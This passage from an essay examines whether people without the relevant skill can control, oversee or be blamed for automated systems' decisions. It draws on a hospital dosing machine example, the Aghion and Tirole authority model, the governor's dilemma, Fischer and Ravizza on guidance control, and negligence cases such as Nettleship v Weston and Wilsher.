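Skilled people can also lose control when they lack information or time. In one of Chin and colleagues' examples, a truck driver can't see the road because the sun is directly in front of him. They also mention the loss of Air France Flight 447, in which ice crystals temporarily blocked the airspeed sensors, making their readings unreliable. A paramedic who finds several critical patients may have plenty of skill and information but too little time to choose whom to treat first.

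One can often tell these problems apart by asking what would solve them. The truck driver needs a sun visor, and the paramedic needs a second paramedic. More charts wouldn't help Ana, and another hour would help only if she spent it learning to read them or asking someone who can.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between general and specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains that a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve. When she stands at the service line with a racquet and ball, she also has the specific ability, because nothing prevents her from serving then. A novice at the same line has the opportunity to serve but lacks the general ability.

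To control tonight's doses, someone needs the specific ability to set them. Neither the pharmacist at home nor Ana has it. The pharmacist has the general ability but lacks the opportunity, which the director could provide in a minute by sending the chart. Ana has the opportunity but lacks the general ability, and it would take her years to become a pharmacist.

The encyclopedia entry also discusses a weaker sense of ability, in which anyone who rolls a six was able to roll a six. Ana is able to stop an overdose in this weak sense, since she might press the button at the right moment. But she lacks the intentional ability to stop one, which requires some control over whether she succeeds.

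The line between skill and information can move, though, because designers can often reduce the skill a task requires by presenting information differently. For example, the hospital could display a red warning next to any dose that needs checking. Ana would then only have to notice the warning and ring the pharmacist, which she can do as well as anyone. Someone would still have to decide which doses should trigger the warning.

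### What an unskilled person might control

There are at least three defensible views about what people like Ana control. The *strict view* is that a person without competence has no control. The *veto view* is that the power to stop something is already a degree of control. The *second-order view* is that people can control a task they can't do if they have second-order competence, which is skill at choosing, instructing, checking and replacing those who can do it.

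An example by the philosopher Seth Shabo, which Shepherd discusses, supports the strict view. It's up to Tom whether he picks the lottery ticket on the left, which happens to be the winner, but it doesn't follow that it's up to him whether he picks the winning ticket. Similarly, it's up to Ana whether she cancels the midnight dose, which may be the dangerous one, but it doesn't follow that it's up to her whether she cancels the dangerous dose. She lacks control over whether she stops dangerous doses, which is the control the hospital wanted her to have when it gave her the button.

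Defenders of the veto view can point out that Tom does control which ticket he takes. Similarly, Ana can cancel every dose to make sure the machine doesn't overdose anyone tonight. By Shepherd's measure, her control over that goal is nearly perfect, but it is also crude, because patients would go without their medicine. Crude control can still be very useful when stopping does little harm and the danger is easy to see. A shopper who knows nothing about escalators can press the red button when someone's scarf gets caught.

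The second-order view is appealing because it fits how people live. A patient who needs a new hip can't perform the operation, but she can ask her doctor for advice, compare surgeons' results, get a second opinion and go elsewhere if she isn't satisfied. If she had to be a surgeon to have any control over her treatment, hardly anyone would control anything important in a society with a division of labour. She also doesn't need to understand surgery to judge how it went, because in a few months she will know whether she can walk without pain.

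But some of her success may be due to other people's competence. In a country whose regulators quickly remove bad surgeons, a patient who picks a surgeon at random will nearly always get a good one. Like Mike, she has a high success rate and no skill. One could test for second-order competence by considering how the original patient would do in a country with weaker regulation, where a third of the surgeons are bad. If she has it, she will still do much better than someone picking at random.

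Applied to the same four cases, the three views give these results:

| Case | Strict view | Veto view | Second-order view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis novice | No control of the shot | Controls only whether to swing | No control, because nobody can take over in time |
| Passenger at an aircraft's controls | No control of the flight | Almost none, because an aircraft can't safely stop in mid-air | Some, if the passenger can get help by radio and follow it |
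| Ana | No control of whether doses are right | Controls whether the machine's dose goes ahead | Some, if she knows when to ring the pharmacist |
| Committee that can't tell when its policy is failing | No control of whether the policy works | Controls whether the policy continues | Some, if it can find someone reliable to tell it |

The passenger's case is the hardest for the veto view. The passenger has great causal power over what happens to everyone on board, since pushing the controls forward has an enormous effect, but can do almost nothing alone to stop safely. An unskilled veto is valuable only if there is a safe state to return to, such as a parked car or a switched-off escalator.

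Ana's difficulty is knowing when to ask. If she cannot tell good doses from bad ones, she has to ring the pharmacist about all of them, or about a few at random. The director could give her a rule that requires no knowledge of pharmacology, such as ringing about any dose more than double the previous day's. She would then have some second-order competence, but only for the kinds of error the rule covers.

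These views are mostly about different goals, so they conflict less than they appear to. Ana controls whether the machine's doses go ahead, but not whether patients get the right ones. Chin and colleagues allow for this when they say that someone can be in control of one goal but not another, even if one is part of the other. The strict view is right about the goal that usually matters most, but goes too far if it implies that Ana controls nothing or that borrowed skill never counts.

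### How much skill is enough?

Shepherd treats skill, like control, as a matter of degree. People can become more skilled by succeeding more often at a goal, at more of the goals in their field, or in a wider range of circumstances. Skill also requires good plans. In one of Shepherd's examples, a basketball player called Fish can execute almost any move he plans, but his plans rarely help his team, and his coaches may prefer a teammate with slightly less control and better judgement. Similarly, a manager who gets everyone to follow a useless rule controls their compliance but doesn't achieve what the rule was meant to achieve.

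Some invented figures show what degrees of skill might look like on Ana's ward. Suppose the machine releases 1,000 doses and 20 of them are wrong:

| Who holds the button | Wrong doses cancelled (of 20) | Right doses cancelled (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, guessing | 1 | 49 |
| Nurse with some training | 10 | 98 |
| Pharmacist | 18 | 10 |

Ana cancels 5 per cent of right doses and 5 per cent of wrong ones, so she has no control over whether patients get the right doses. Raising both rates equally wouldn't give her any. The nurse has some control, since she cancels half of the wrong doses and only a tenth of the right ones, and the pharmacist has a great deal.

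Doing better than chance is therefore a natural minimum for this kind of control, but it may not be enough to justify giving someone the button. The nurse cancels almost ten right doses for every wrong one. Patients probably benefit if cancelling a dose only delays it while a pharmacist checks it, but they could be worse off than if she had never intervened if she has to guess a replacement each time.

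Competence comes in degrees, and people set thresholds for particular purposes. Chin and colleagues let the context determine what counts as reliable. An engineer might require corridor lights to work 95 per cent of the time, but that threshold would be dangerously low for an aircraft.

### A committee that can't tell when its policy is failing

Suppose a town uses software to rank families who need emergency housing. A committee of councillors adopted it, meets every month and can scrap it by a majority vote. After an update, the software starts misreading one of the forms and pushes families with disabled children down the list. Every councillor receives a monthly report that contains the evidence, but none of them can interpret the statistics. The average waiting time on the first page looks fine, so they keep the software.

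The committee passes the reversibility test because its members take part in a decision procedure that can end the arrangement. The councillors can also set goals without technical skill, because deciding which families should come first is largely a political question. But they can't tell that the software has stopped following their priorities.

Defenders of the strict view will compare the committee to the tennis novice. The councillors' votes don't depend on whether the policy is working, just as the novice's swing doesn't guide the ball to where the novice wants it. Voting more often wouldn't help. If the councillors stopped using the report and tossed a coin at every meeting, scrapping the software on heads, they would have a seven-in-eight chance of ending a failing policy within three meetings, but the same chance of ending a successful one. They wanted to keep the policy while it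 worked and end it when it failed, and the coin gives them no control over that.

One reply is that people can have control and use it badly, as when a driver in control of a car doesn't notice a cyclist. But the driver could have noticed by looking more carefully, whereas the councillors wouldn't see the problem however carefully they read the report. The reply shows only that the committee controls whether the policy continues, not whether it does what they adopted it to do.

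The corridor lights seemed easier because anyone can see whether a corridor is lit. The office staff already had enough competence to decide when to reverse their decision, so the example can't show that competence is unnecessary. They were also right to be happy with their lights. The councillors are just as happy with their software, but they don't know that it no longer serves their purposes.

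Still, the committee has much better prospects than the novice. Nobody can hit the ball for the novice once it is in the air, but the councillors have a month between meetings. An auditor could explain the figures to them, or a parent could bring them a folder of rejected applications, and they could scrap the software at the next vote. Being able to reverse a decision therefore gives people part of overall control, the power to end an arrangement. To use that power for their own purposes, they also need to be able to recognise failure or find someone who can.

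Finding that person takes skill too. Suppose the committee hires two auditors, and one reports a serious error while the other reports nothing unusual. The councillors could ask each auditor to explain the other's mistake, check how their past warnings turned out, and find out whether either has worked for the software company. These checks take less statistical knowledge than the audit did, but they take some judgement. Councillors who can't carry them out still have the authority to scrap the software, but whether they do so at the right time depends on which auditor they happen to believe.

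## Who decides when the person in authority knows less than those below?

If the councillors always do what their auditor recommends, the auditor decides whether the town keeps its housing software, although only the councillors can vote on it. Economists have studied the same situation in firms, where managers approve proposals from people who know far more than they do. The best-known model, from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), explains how someone can hold formal authority without real authority, as Ana does when she simply follows the pharmacist's advice. In their opening example, shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate it, and those executives often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

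Their explanation follows the sociologist Max Weber, who observed that officials can have substantial control over a bureaucracy without owning any of it. A superior can always reverse her subordinate's decision, but she will let it stand if he is much better informed and wants roughly what she wants.

### Why a superior approves what she can't judge

In the model, a superior (she) and a subordinate (he) can carry out one of at least three projects, or none. The projects look identical until somebody investigates them. Doing nothing is worth zero to both. The superior's favourite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth b to him. Some projects are so bad that neither person would want to pick a project at random.

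The superior's and subordinate's interests partly overlap. If the subordinate's favourite goes ahead, the superior gets αB on average, where α is above 0 and at most 1. When α is 1, his favourite is as good for her as her own. If the superior's favourite goes ahead, the subordinate gets βb on average, where β has the same range.

The superior and the subordinate can both investigate the projects. She has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and he has probability e. If an investigation fails, the person who carried it out learns nothing. Raising these probabilities takes effort, C(E) for her and c(e) for him, and each further increase takes more effort than the last.

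Suppose the superior has formal authority. If her investigation succeeds, she picks her favourite project. If only the subordinate's succeeds, he recommends his own favourite, and she has three options. She can pick a project at random, which she expects to go badly, do nothing and get zero, or accept his recommendation and get αB on average. Since αB is more than zero, she accepts. The expected payoffs are therefore:

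Superior: EB + (1 − E)eαB − C(E)

Subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − c(e)

The first term on each line covers cases where the superior knows what the projects are worth, and the second covers cases where only the subordinate knows. If neither knows, nothing happens and both get zero.

Suppose the superior finds out 20 per cent of the time and the subordinate 70 per cent of the time, independently of each other:

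| Who knows what the projects are worth | How often | Who determines the decision | Who would determine it if the subordinate had formal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% | Superior | Subordinate |
| Only the superior | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% | Superior | Superior |
| Only the subordinate | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% | Subordinate | Subordinate |
| Neither | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% | Nobody | Nobody |

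The superior has the right to make every one of these decisions, but she has real authority in only 20 per cent of them. The subordinate has real authority in 56 per cent, and in the other 24 per cent neither of them can act. The superior signs every approved project, so the signatures don't show which of the two had real authority.

People do behave this way in the laboratory. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned the model into a card game and ran it with 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. Each pair of players saw 36 cards, one of them face up and worth 10 points to each player. Of the 35 face-down cards, one paid the superior 40 points, one paid the subordinate 40, and 33 paid nothing. Picking a face-down card at random earned the superior only about two points on average. Superiors who had learned nothing about the cards followed the subordinate's recommendation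 94.1 per cent of the time.

A superior who knows nothing can sometimes do more than approve whatever her subordinate recommends. In the basic model, she accepts any recommendation because the subordinate's favourite project never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a version in which one of the plausible projects would harm her. If the subordinate can offer proof that she can check, she can refuse to approve his proposal until he shows that it isn't the harmful one. For example, a finance director who can't judge an engineering plan can still demand a fixed-price contract before approving it.

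### Scrutiny and initiative

It might seem that the superior should simply investigate more. But that reduces the subordinate's reasons to investigate, as one can see from how much effort suits each of them. Each keeps working until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in:

Superior: (1 − αe)B = C′(E)

Subordinate: (1 − E)b = c′(e)

The right-hand sides are the costs of slightly more effort. The left-hand side of the second line contains 1 − E because the subordinate's knowledge gets him his favourite project only when the superior hasn't found out for herself, which happens with that probability. His own work is therefore worth less to him the more often she finds out.

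Suppose the superior in the example triples her chance of finding out, from 20 to 60 per cent. The subordinate's chance of getting his way when he knows falls from 80 to 40 per cent. If his effort falls in proportion, he finds out 35 per cent of the time instead of 70. The superior then makes 60 per cent of decisions and the subordinate 14 per cent, while the share in which nobody can act rises from 24 to 26 per cent. If her favourite project is worth 100 to her and his is worth 90 to her, her average payoff rises only from 70.4 to 72.6, before subtracting anything for her extra work.

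Aghion and Tirole are concerned with work in which somebody has to discover what is worth doing. In such work, a boss who is likely to overrule the answer gives people less reason to look for one. In ordinary monitoring, by contrast, everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzling money, and closer checks make people behave better.

A superior may also learn little because she has too many subordinates or because a decision is urgent, and either gives the people below her more real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best-run firm is always somewhat overloaded, since an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. But overload helps in Aghion and Tirole's model because a subordinate loses heart when someone keeps overruling him. A dosing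 system doesn't calculate more carefully when nobody is checking it, so its overloaded overseer loses control without getting any extra initiative in return.

### When to give up the right to decide

The superior can go further and transfer formal authority to the subordinate. If both know what the projects are worth, he now chooses the one he prefers. If only she knows, she recommends her favourite and he accepts it, for the same reason that she used to accept his. If what each of them knows stays the same, the transfer changes the outcome only when both know, which is 14 per cent of cases.

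The main argument for transferring the right to decide is that it encourages the subordinate to learn more. His condition becomes (1 − βE)b = c′(e), so he benefits from what he learns even when the superior has learned it too. Suppose the transfer raises his chance of finding out from 70 to 80 per cent, while hers stays at 20. If his favourite project is worth 90 to her, her average payoff rises from 70.4 to 76. If it is worth only 60, her average payoff falls from 53.6 to 52, and she should keep the right to decide.

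Transferring authority can also make a job more attractive, because people value having the final say over matters that affect them. Combining the two arguments, Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to give up decisions that matter little to them and a great deal to the subordinate, decisions they trust the subordinate to make, and decisions too new for them to have much experience with. Superiors should keep the decisions they already understand well.

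Fehr and colleagues found that people are more attached to authority than the model predicts. When superiors could expect to earn more by giving up the right to decide, they did so only about 40 per cent of the time. They seem to have disliked being overruled. Those whose partner had just overruled them were less likely to give up authority in the next round than those who had learned nothing, even when giving it up would have earned them more. Lacking authority also discouraged subordinates more than predicted. Between 30 and 50 per cent of them, depending on the version of the game, made no effort, though a little effort cost almost nothing.

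Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority In Organizations* that formal authority stays at the top because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. In their view, the most a boss can offer is a promise not to interfere, which lasts as long as both sides benefit from keeping it. Ana's authority over the dosing system would then be only informal, because the hospital director could take it away. But the director was asleep at midnight, and by the next morning it was too late to overrule Ana because the patient had already received the drug. When a decision takes effect quickly and can't be undone, a promise not to interfere may work much like a permanent transfer of authority.

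### Ana as the superior

Ana occupies the superior's place in the model, even though the director delegated to her, because at the moment of the override she has the right to decide and the dosing system or the pharmacist proposes what to do. Her E is close to zero. An ordinary superior could raise E by working harder, but Ana could study the dosing chart for hours and learn nothing from it.

When E is zero, the superior's expected payoff shrinks to eαB, so it depends on how often the adviser knows the answer and how closely the adviser's aims match hers. Second-order competence, described in the previous section, still matters because Ana can choose whom to ring even though she can't raise E. Aghion and Tirole mention recruitment, training, career paths and rules as ways to bring subordinates' aims closer to their superior's.

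The model also explains why giving Ana the button did so little good. Giving people authority encourages them to find things out, but this helps only if they can. The director gave the decision to Ana, the one person involved who couldn't have learned the right dose by trying harder.

On the ward, Ana is in a worse position than the superior. The superior can always refuse to approve anything and receive a payoff of zero, which is tolerable. If Ana does nothing, the machine's dose goes ahead, so the system can exercise real authority without anyone's approval.

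The other difference is that a subordinate in the model admits when he has learned nothing, because a badly chosen project could hurt him too. A bad dose can't hurt the dosing system, and unless its designers have built in a warning, its bad doses look the same on Ana's screen as its good ones.

Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the listener can verify instantly, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. Whether information is hard seems to depend on the listener's skill as well as on the information itself. A doctor could use the patient's kidney results to verify that a dose is too high, but Ana can't use them to check what the pharmacist tells her. She could instead ring a second pharmacist who has no stake in the first one's answer. *Behavioural feasible set* reviews research on a more formal version of this, in which advocates for opposing options compete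 and the loser can appeal. This discourages both sides from presenting the evidence selectively.

An adviser can also gain real authority by deciding which options the superior can choose from. *Behavioural feasible set* applies this to AI systems that propose options and frame the trade-offs, while managers keep the formal right to sign off. If Ana's terminal offered her 8, 10 or 12 milligrams and the patient needed 2, the system would have excluded the right dose before she made the final choice.

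Workers describe similar arrangements. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI in healthcare, finance and management, found that in its finance cases the software made the consequential decision and the staff had to explain it to customers. In the management cases, the software's output became the default instruction. One participant said that the AI's recommendation "becomes the starting point". The finance staff were worse placed than Ana, who can at least press a button, because they had no formal authority over the decisions they were explaining.

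### The governor's dilemma

A superior who can't do a task herself can appoint the most capable people available, but *The governor's dilemma*, by Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, argues that competent agents are hard to control. The paper uses "governor" for anyone who governs through others, whether a democratic government, a dictator or an international organisation. All governors rely on agents because none can do everything alone. Competent agents gain leverage because the governor depends on what they contribute, and they may use it to pursue their own ends. But tight control prevents agents from developing and using their abilities, which risks policies that fail.

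The career of Albrecht von Wallenstein, a Bohemian nobleman who commanded armies in the Thirty Years War, shows both risks. In 1625 Emperor Ferdinand II needed an army that he couldn't afford, and Wallenstein raised one for him. Wallenstein's success made the German princes fear him, and in 1630 they pressed Ferdinand into dismissing him. The next year a Swedish army crushed the emperor's remaining forces at Breitenfeld. Ferdinand had regained control but lost competence, so he called Wallenstein back and gave him sweeping powers. Wallenstein then began negotiating with the enemy on his own account. Ferdinand couldn't easily remove him because the army's officers might side with Wallenstein. In 1634 a group of officers who had stayed loyal to the emperor killed Wallenstein.

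Ferdinand's changes of course fit another claim by Abbott and colleagues, that such arrangements tend to be unstable. They distinguish four. In delegation, the governor grants authority and can still direct the agent or take the authority back. In trusteeship, the governor grants authority and gives up the power to direct its use, as governments do with independent central banks. The other two use agents who already have their own authority. In cooptation, the governor keeps these agents under orders, as when a colonial ruler governs through local chiefs. In orchestration, the governor persuades them to work towards its goals, as when an international agency enlists charities. A governor who is unhappy with the balance between competence and control in one arrangement may switch to another and later become unhappy with that one too.

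Wallenstein's power over Ferdinand had a different source from the subordinate's power in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the subordinate gets his way because the superior doesn't know which project is best. Ferdinand had grown suspicious of Wallenstein well before the end, but dismissing him again could have lost the emperor his army. A superior who lacks knowledge, as Ana does, needs a second opinion. One who depends too heavily on a single agent needs someone else who could do the job. A hospital that can no longer calculate doses without its software is in Ferdinand's position, even if its pharmacists can see exactly what is wrong with the software.

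The trade-off may not hold at low levels of competence. In *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, Huber and McCarty (2004) modelled governments whose officials have little capacity to carry out policy. They found that low capacity weakens officials' incentives to comply with legislation, which makes it harder for politicians to get the actions they want. For example, a tax inspector who will probably misapply a new rule however hard he tries has little to gain from trying, and punishing bad results won't change that. Appointing less capable people is therefore not a reliable way to gain control. The governor's dilemma fits best when agents are competent enough to do what the governor asks but may choose not to.

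### What real authority leaves open

Aghion and Tirole treat competence mainly as information. Once someone in their model knows which project is best, carrying it out takes no skill, so a nurse who knows the right dose but can't set the pump would still have real authority. They mention the relative competence of the two parties only in a footnote, as another factor that might affect who should have authority.

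Real authority therefore differs from control in the sense of the competence condition. Suppose a confident but incompetent consultant persuades the councillors to scrap housing software that works well. He has real authority over their decision because he determines it. But if he is trying to get families housed sooner, he can't reliably do that, and he has no more control over how soon they are housed than the councillors do. The percentages in the worked example show who gets to choose, and they would be the same if the chosen projects regularly went wrong.

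The percentages also don't show who deserves blame. If one of the 56 per cent of decisions that the subordinate determined ends in disaster, he may have given honest advice based on the best evidence available, or he may have recommended, for his own benefit, a project he knew was dangerous. The superior's figure may be only 20 per cent because she was too lazy to look into the proposals, because her employer gave her 40 subordinates to supervise, or because, like Ana, she never had the training to understand what she was approving. The model's percentages are the same in all three cases, but most people would judge the three superiors very differently.

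A version of this problem arises in liability law. Aghion and Tirole describe the traditional view that superiors should be liable for harm to outsiders if they had direct power to intervene and the subordinate can't afford to pay. They also report growing support among legal specialists for taking real authority into account, so that a director who supervises two subsidiaries would bear more liability than one who supervises 20. That seems fair to the overstretched director, but it could reward people for taking on more than they can supervise.

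*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) proposes a test for whether someone's approval is more than a formality. The person must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and have real power to override the recommendation or refer it to someone else. Otherwise, the paper warns, people may take the blame for outcomes they could not meaningfully control. Ana fails this test, even though she has the chart, the telephone and the button, because she can't read the evidence she would need to inspect.

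## Is an unskilled delegate to blame for a bad outcome?

On the night of the overdose, Ana looked at a chart she couldn't read and left the button alone, and the machine's dose badly harmed a patient. One can argue in three steps that she isn't to blame:

1. People are to blame for an outcome only if they controlled it.
2. People control an outcome only if they are competent to steer it towards their aims.
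3. Ana wasn't competent to steer the dosing, so she isn't to blame for the overdose.

The first step is the control condition on responsibility, and the second is the competence condition. Both are plausible, and many people would welcome the conclusion, but the same steps would excuse an impostor who forges a medical degree, operates on a child and kills her. He also lacks the competence to control the operation, and the less he knows about surgery, the stronger his defence is. That can't be right, so at least one premise must be revised. Perhaps blame requires only a kind of control that takes little skill, or perhaps it is enough to have had control earlier, as the impostor did when he forged the degree.

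### Guidance control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control. They imagine Sally, who is driving a car with dual controls while an instructor sits beside her. She steers right, and the car goes right. If she had tried to go anywhere else, the instructor would have turned the car right anyway. Sally therefore lacks *regulative* control, which is control over which of several things happens, but she has *guidance* control because she steers the car herself. Fischer and Ravizza think that the control required for moral responsibility is no more than guidance control.

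Guidance control depends on the process that leads a person to act, called the mechanism. The mechanism must be the person's own, which means roughly that she accepts that others may fairly hold her to account for the actions it produces. It must also respond to reasons. She must recognise reasons in a pattern that an outsider could understand, and there must be at least one possible situation in which she would act differently because she had good reason to.

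Ana's decision to leave the button alone meets these requirements. She made it by ordinary deliberation, and she would have pressed the button if the pharmacist had called to say that the dose was dangerous. Neither requires knowledge of pharmacology. If blame requires only guidance control, the second premise is false, at least when it concerns people's actions rather than their outcomes.

For a person to be responsible for an outcome, Fischer and Ravizza also require the outcome to depend in the right way on what the person does. In one of their examples, John sees a child drowning and decides not to bother swimming out. He doesn't know that sharks would have stopped him before he reached the child. They think John may be responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. Someone who responds to reasons but can't carry out the task is in a similar position. If a nurse knows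 the right dose but can't set the pump, she controls whether she tries, but not whether the patient gets the right dose.

Ana has nearly the opposite problem. Pressing the button would have stopped the overdose, but she couldn't see from the chart that she had a reason to press it. Whether she had guidance control depends on how we describe the mechanism behind her inaction. It could be her ordinary deliberation, which responds to phone calls, alarms and instructions, or her reading of dosing charts, which responds to nothing. Fischer and Ravizza have no general rule for choosing between such descriptions, and Taylor (2010), in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*, objects that their theory relies on spurious intuitions about mechanisms. Ordinary deliberation seems the more natural description. If it is right, Ana had the control that blame requires, and any excuse must come from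 her ignorance.

### What could she have done?

Ignorance is a good excuse only if nobody could fairly have expected the person to do better. H. L. A. Hart proposed a two-part test for this in a 1961 essay on criminal negligence. The first question is whether the accused failed to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken in the circumstances. The second is whether the accused, given their own mental and physical capacities, could have taken them. Hart thought punishment for negligence could be just only if the answer to both was yes. Greenberg explains in *But What Does that Say About Me?* that Hart's mental capacities include thinking before acting, remembering what one has to do and telling dangerous situations from harmless ones. A person who has these capacities can't escape blame just by saying "I didn't think".

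For Ana, the answers depend on which precaution we consider. Neither she nor most reasonable people could have spotted the overdose on the chart. She could have rung the pharmacist, but she had no particular reason to ring about bed 4. Weeks earlier, she could have asked for training or for a simple rule about when to ring, and a reasonable manager probably would have.

Greenberg points out that Hart's second question is hard to answer. If a pharmacist misses an overdose at four in the morning, we could ask whether he could have spotted it, or whether he could have spotted it while tired and distracted. The more of his actual condition we hold fixed, the more likely it is that he couldn't have. Tony Honoré, a legal philosopher who wrote *Responsibility and Fault* (1999), avoids this difficulty by requiring only a general capacity to succeed, which a person has if they usually manage this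 sort of thing when they try. A pharmacist who catches most wrong doses has that capacity, so he can't excuse a miss by saying that he was unable to catch that particular one. Ana doesn't have it, because she can only guess.

Joseph Raz, who was Hart's student, reaches similar verdicts for different reasons. He holds that people are responsible for what results from their powers of rational agency, whether those powers work well or misfire, as long as nothing has blocked them and the conduct falls within the person's "domain of secure competence", meaning the things that person can do easily. Reading a decimal point is within the pharmacist's domain, so he is responsible if he misreads one. Checking a dose is outside Ana's domain, but remembering to return a call is well within it. If a nurse had left her a message about bed 4 and she forgot to call back, Raz would hold her responsible for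 forgetting.

Raz also thinks that people benefit from being held responsible for their slips, because it acknowledges that they are masters of what they do. A pharmacist might feel insulted if colleagues told him he couldn't have been expected to read the chart correctly, while Ana could be relieved to hear the same remark.

All of these views make skilled people easier to blame than unskilled ones for the same missed overdose. But they don't show that everyone who had the capacity to avoid a harm deserves blame for it. Andrew Simester, a criminal law theorist, objects to Hart that a capacity to do better doesn't explain why failing to use it reflects badly on someone. Greenberg agrees, and applies the objection to Raz too. In the American case *State v Williams* (1971), two Native American parents didn't take their baby to a doctor because they thought he only had toothache. They were also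 afraid that the authorities would take him away, which was a reasonable fear at the time. He died of an infection, and a court convicted them of manslaughter. Greenberg thinks that they had the capacity to see how ill he was but still didn't deserve punishment.

Marcia Baron replies that we normally blame people who do wrong unless they have an excuse, so a negligent person's failure to take simple precautions may be enough to blame them. Greenberg would also require the failure to show ill will or too little concern for others. That requirement seems right for blame. If Ana didn't return the nurse's call because she was embarrassed to admit that she couldn't read the chart, she cared too much about her dignity and too little about the patient. But failing to return it because she was evacuating another ward during a fire wouldn't reflect badly on her.

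### Fault in taking the job

The impostor is still a problem for these views. Surgery is outside his domain of secure competence, and he has no general capacity to succeed at it. To explain why he is to blame for the child's death, one has to go back to the forged degree.

A person can be responsible for an outcome they couldn't control at the time because of an earlier choice they could control. Philosophers call this derivative responsibility. In Raz's example, a driver doesn't check his brakes when he should, and later can't stop before hitting the car in front. He is responsible for the collision because it results from his failure to check. Similarly, an unskilled delegate can be at fault for accepting a role, keeping it, or hiding their unfitness from people who rely on them. The first premise of the argument therefore needs to allow for control at an earlier time.

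Ana accepted the button knowing that she couldn't read dosing charts. She didn't need to foresee the overdose in bed 4 to see the danger, since anyone who agrees to check doses without being able to can expect a bad one to get through eventually. But it isn't clear that her acceptance contributed to the harm. If she had refused, the director might have left the system without an overseer, and the same dose would have gone ahead. In that case, her acceptance made a difference only if it gave others false confidence. Perhaps the nurses would have checked the doses themselves if they hadn't believed someone else was doing it. If not, Ana may be at fault for saying yes without being to blame for the overdose.

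If Ana had told the director plainly that she couldn't read the charts and the director had insisted, she wouldn't have deceived anyone, and the director would be much more to blame. She would still be responsible for how she used the button, for example if she cancelled doses on a hunch.

Derivative responsibility also depends on luck. Suppose a manager at another hospital accepts the same kind of button, knows just as little, and has a year without incident. Some philosophers would blame Ana more because her choice turned out worse. It seems fairer to blame both managers equally for accepting, while recognising that only Ana has to face a patient's family.

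Ana's earlier choice to take the button would give weaker support for blame if the director had told her to take it or lose her job. She could have refused, but so can most people under duress, and we often excuse them anyway. How far the threat excuses her depends on what she stood to lose and how dangerous the job was. It doesn't excuse everything that came afterwards, though. In the months before the overdose, she could, without defying the director, have asked a pharmacist to write her a rule about when to ring.

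Now suppose that the night manager is Ben, who once took a half-day course and believes he can read dosing charts. He misreads this one and lets the dose through. Ben never knowingly took on a job he couldn't do. The philosopher Gideon Rosen argues that people are to blame for acting from ignorance only if their ignorance results from something they knew was wrong, and Ben may never have done anything like that. Hart would ask instead whether Ben could have noticed that he couldn't read the charts properly. He probably could have if a pharmacist had corrected him twice that month. But if nobody had ever checked his work, he may have had no way to find out, because it takes some skill at reading charts to notice that you are reading them badly.

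The hardest case may be someone who had the skill and lost it. A pharmacist is fully competent when she takes the job, but after five years of watching a machine calculate doses, she can no longer calculate them reliably herself. She did nothing wrong by accepting the job, so any fault must lie in keeping it after she had reason to doubt herself. But if her skill declines slowly, she may never have a clear moment of doubt. Raz makes an exception for a driver with dementia, who wouldn't be responsible for forgetting to check the brakes because remembering would take a superhuman effort. But someone who has noticed their memory failing and keeps driving is responsible for that choice, even if they aren't responsible for any particular lapse.

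### Why the law asks for more

Courts that decide who should pay for an accident are much less forgiving of incompetence. The Roman law rule *imperitia culpae adnumeratur* counts lack of skill as fault. Roman jurists applied it to doctors who operated badly and to mule drivers who couldn't control their animals. The jurist Gaius thought the rule was fair even to a driver who was too weak, because people shouldn't take on a task when they know, or ought to know, that their weakness will endanger others. His argument is derivative, since it traces the driver's fault to his earlier choice to take on the work, but under the rule courts didn't have to prove when each driver learned of his weakness.

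English judges faced this question in *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837). Menlove built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. The haystack later caught fire. Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard* reproduces his lawyer's argument that a court should judge gross negligence by "the faculties of the individual, and not by those of other men". The judges rejected this and asked what a person of ordinary prudence would have done, partly because a standard that varied with each person's judgement would be too uncertain to apply.

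In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the same objective standard as a competent driver. Mrs Weston was having a lesson from a family friend, Mr Nettleship, when she failed to straighten the wheel after a corner and hit a lamp post, breaking his kneecap. Lord Denning wrote that a learner's "incompetent best is not good enough". He also said that she wasn't morally at fault, but that the risk should fall on her because she had insurance. The court halved Mr Nettleship's damages because he had shared control of the car.

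*Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* is closer to Ana's case. A junior doctor treating a premature baby put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, so the monitor gave misleading oxygen readings and the baby received too much oxygen. In 1986 most of the Court of Appeal judges held that the standard of care depends on the post, not on the experience of the person in it. One judge disagreed, since he thought it wrong to find a doctor at fault for lacking experience that the doctor was there to acquire. But the court didn't find the junior doctor negligent, because he had asked a more senior doctor to check his work. The senior doctor missed the mistake, and the court found him negligent. (In 1988 the House of Lords ordered a new trial on whether the oxygen had caused the baby's blindness.)

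Ana would fall below the standard if a court treated her post as that of a dose checker, but she might meet it if the court treated her as a night manager with an emergency button. Either way, *Wilsher* suggests that an unskilled delegate's best legal protection is to ask someone skilled.

The objective standard has exceptions. According to CLIC's *Standard of care*, part of a public guide to Hong Kong law, courts compare children with a prudent child of the same age. A driver whose blood sugar suddenly drops may not be negligent if he had no idea he was unfit to drive. Malcomson, in *Breach of Duty in Negligence*, a set of law notes, suggests that children are treated differently because people can see that they are children and take care around them, but can't see most adult limitations. The patient in bed 4 couldn't have known that the person with the override button had never learned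 to read a chart.

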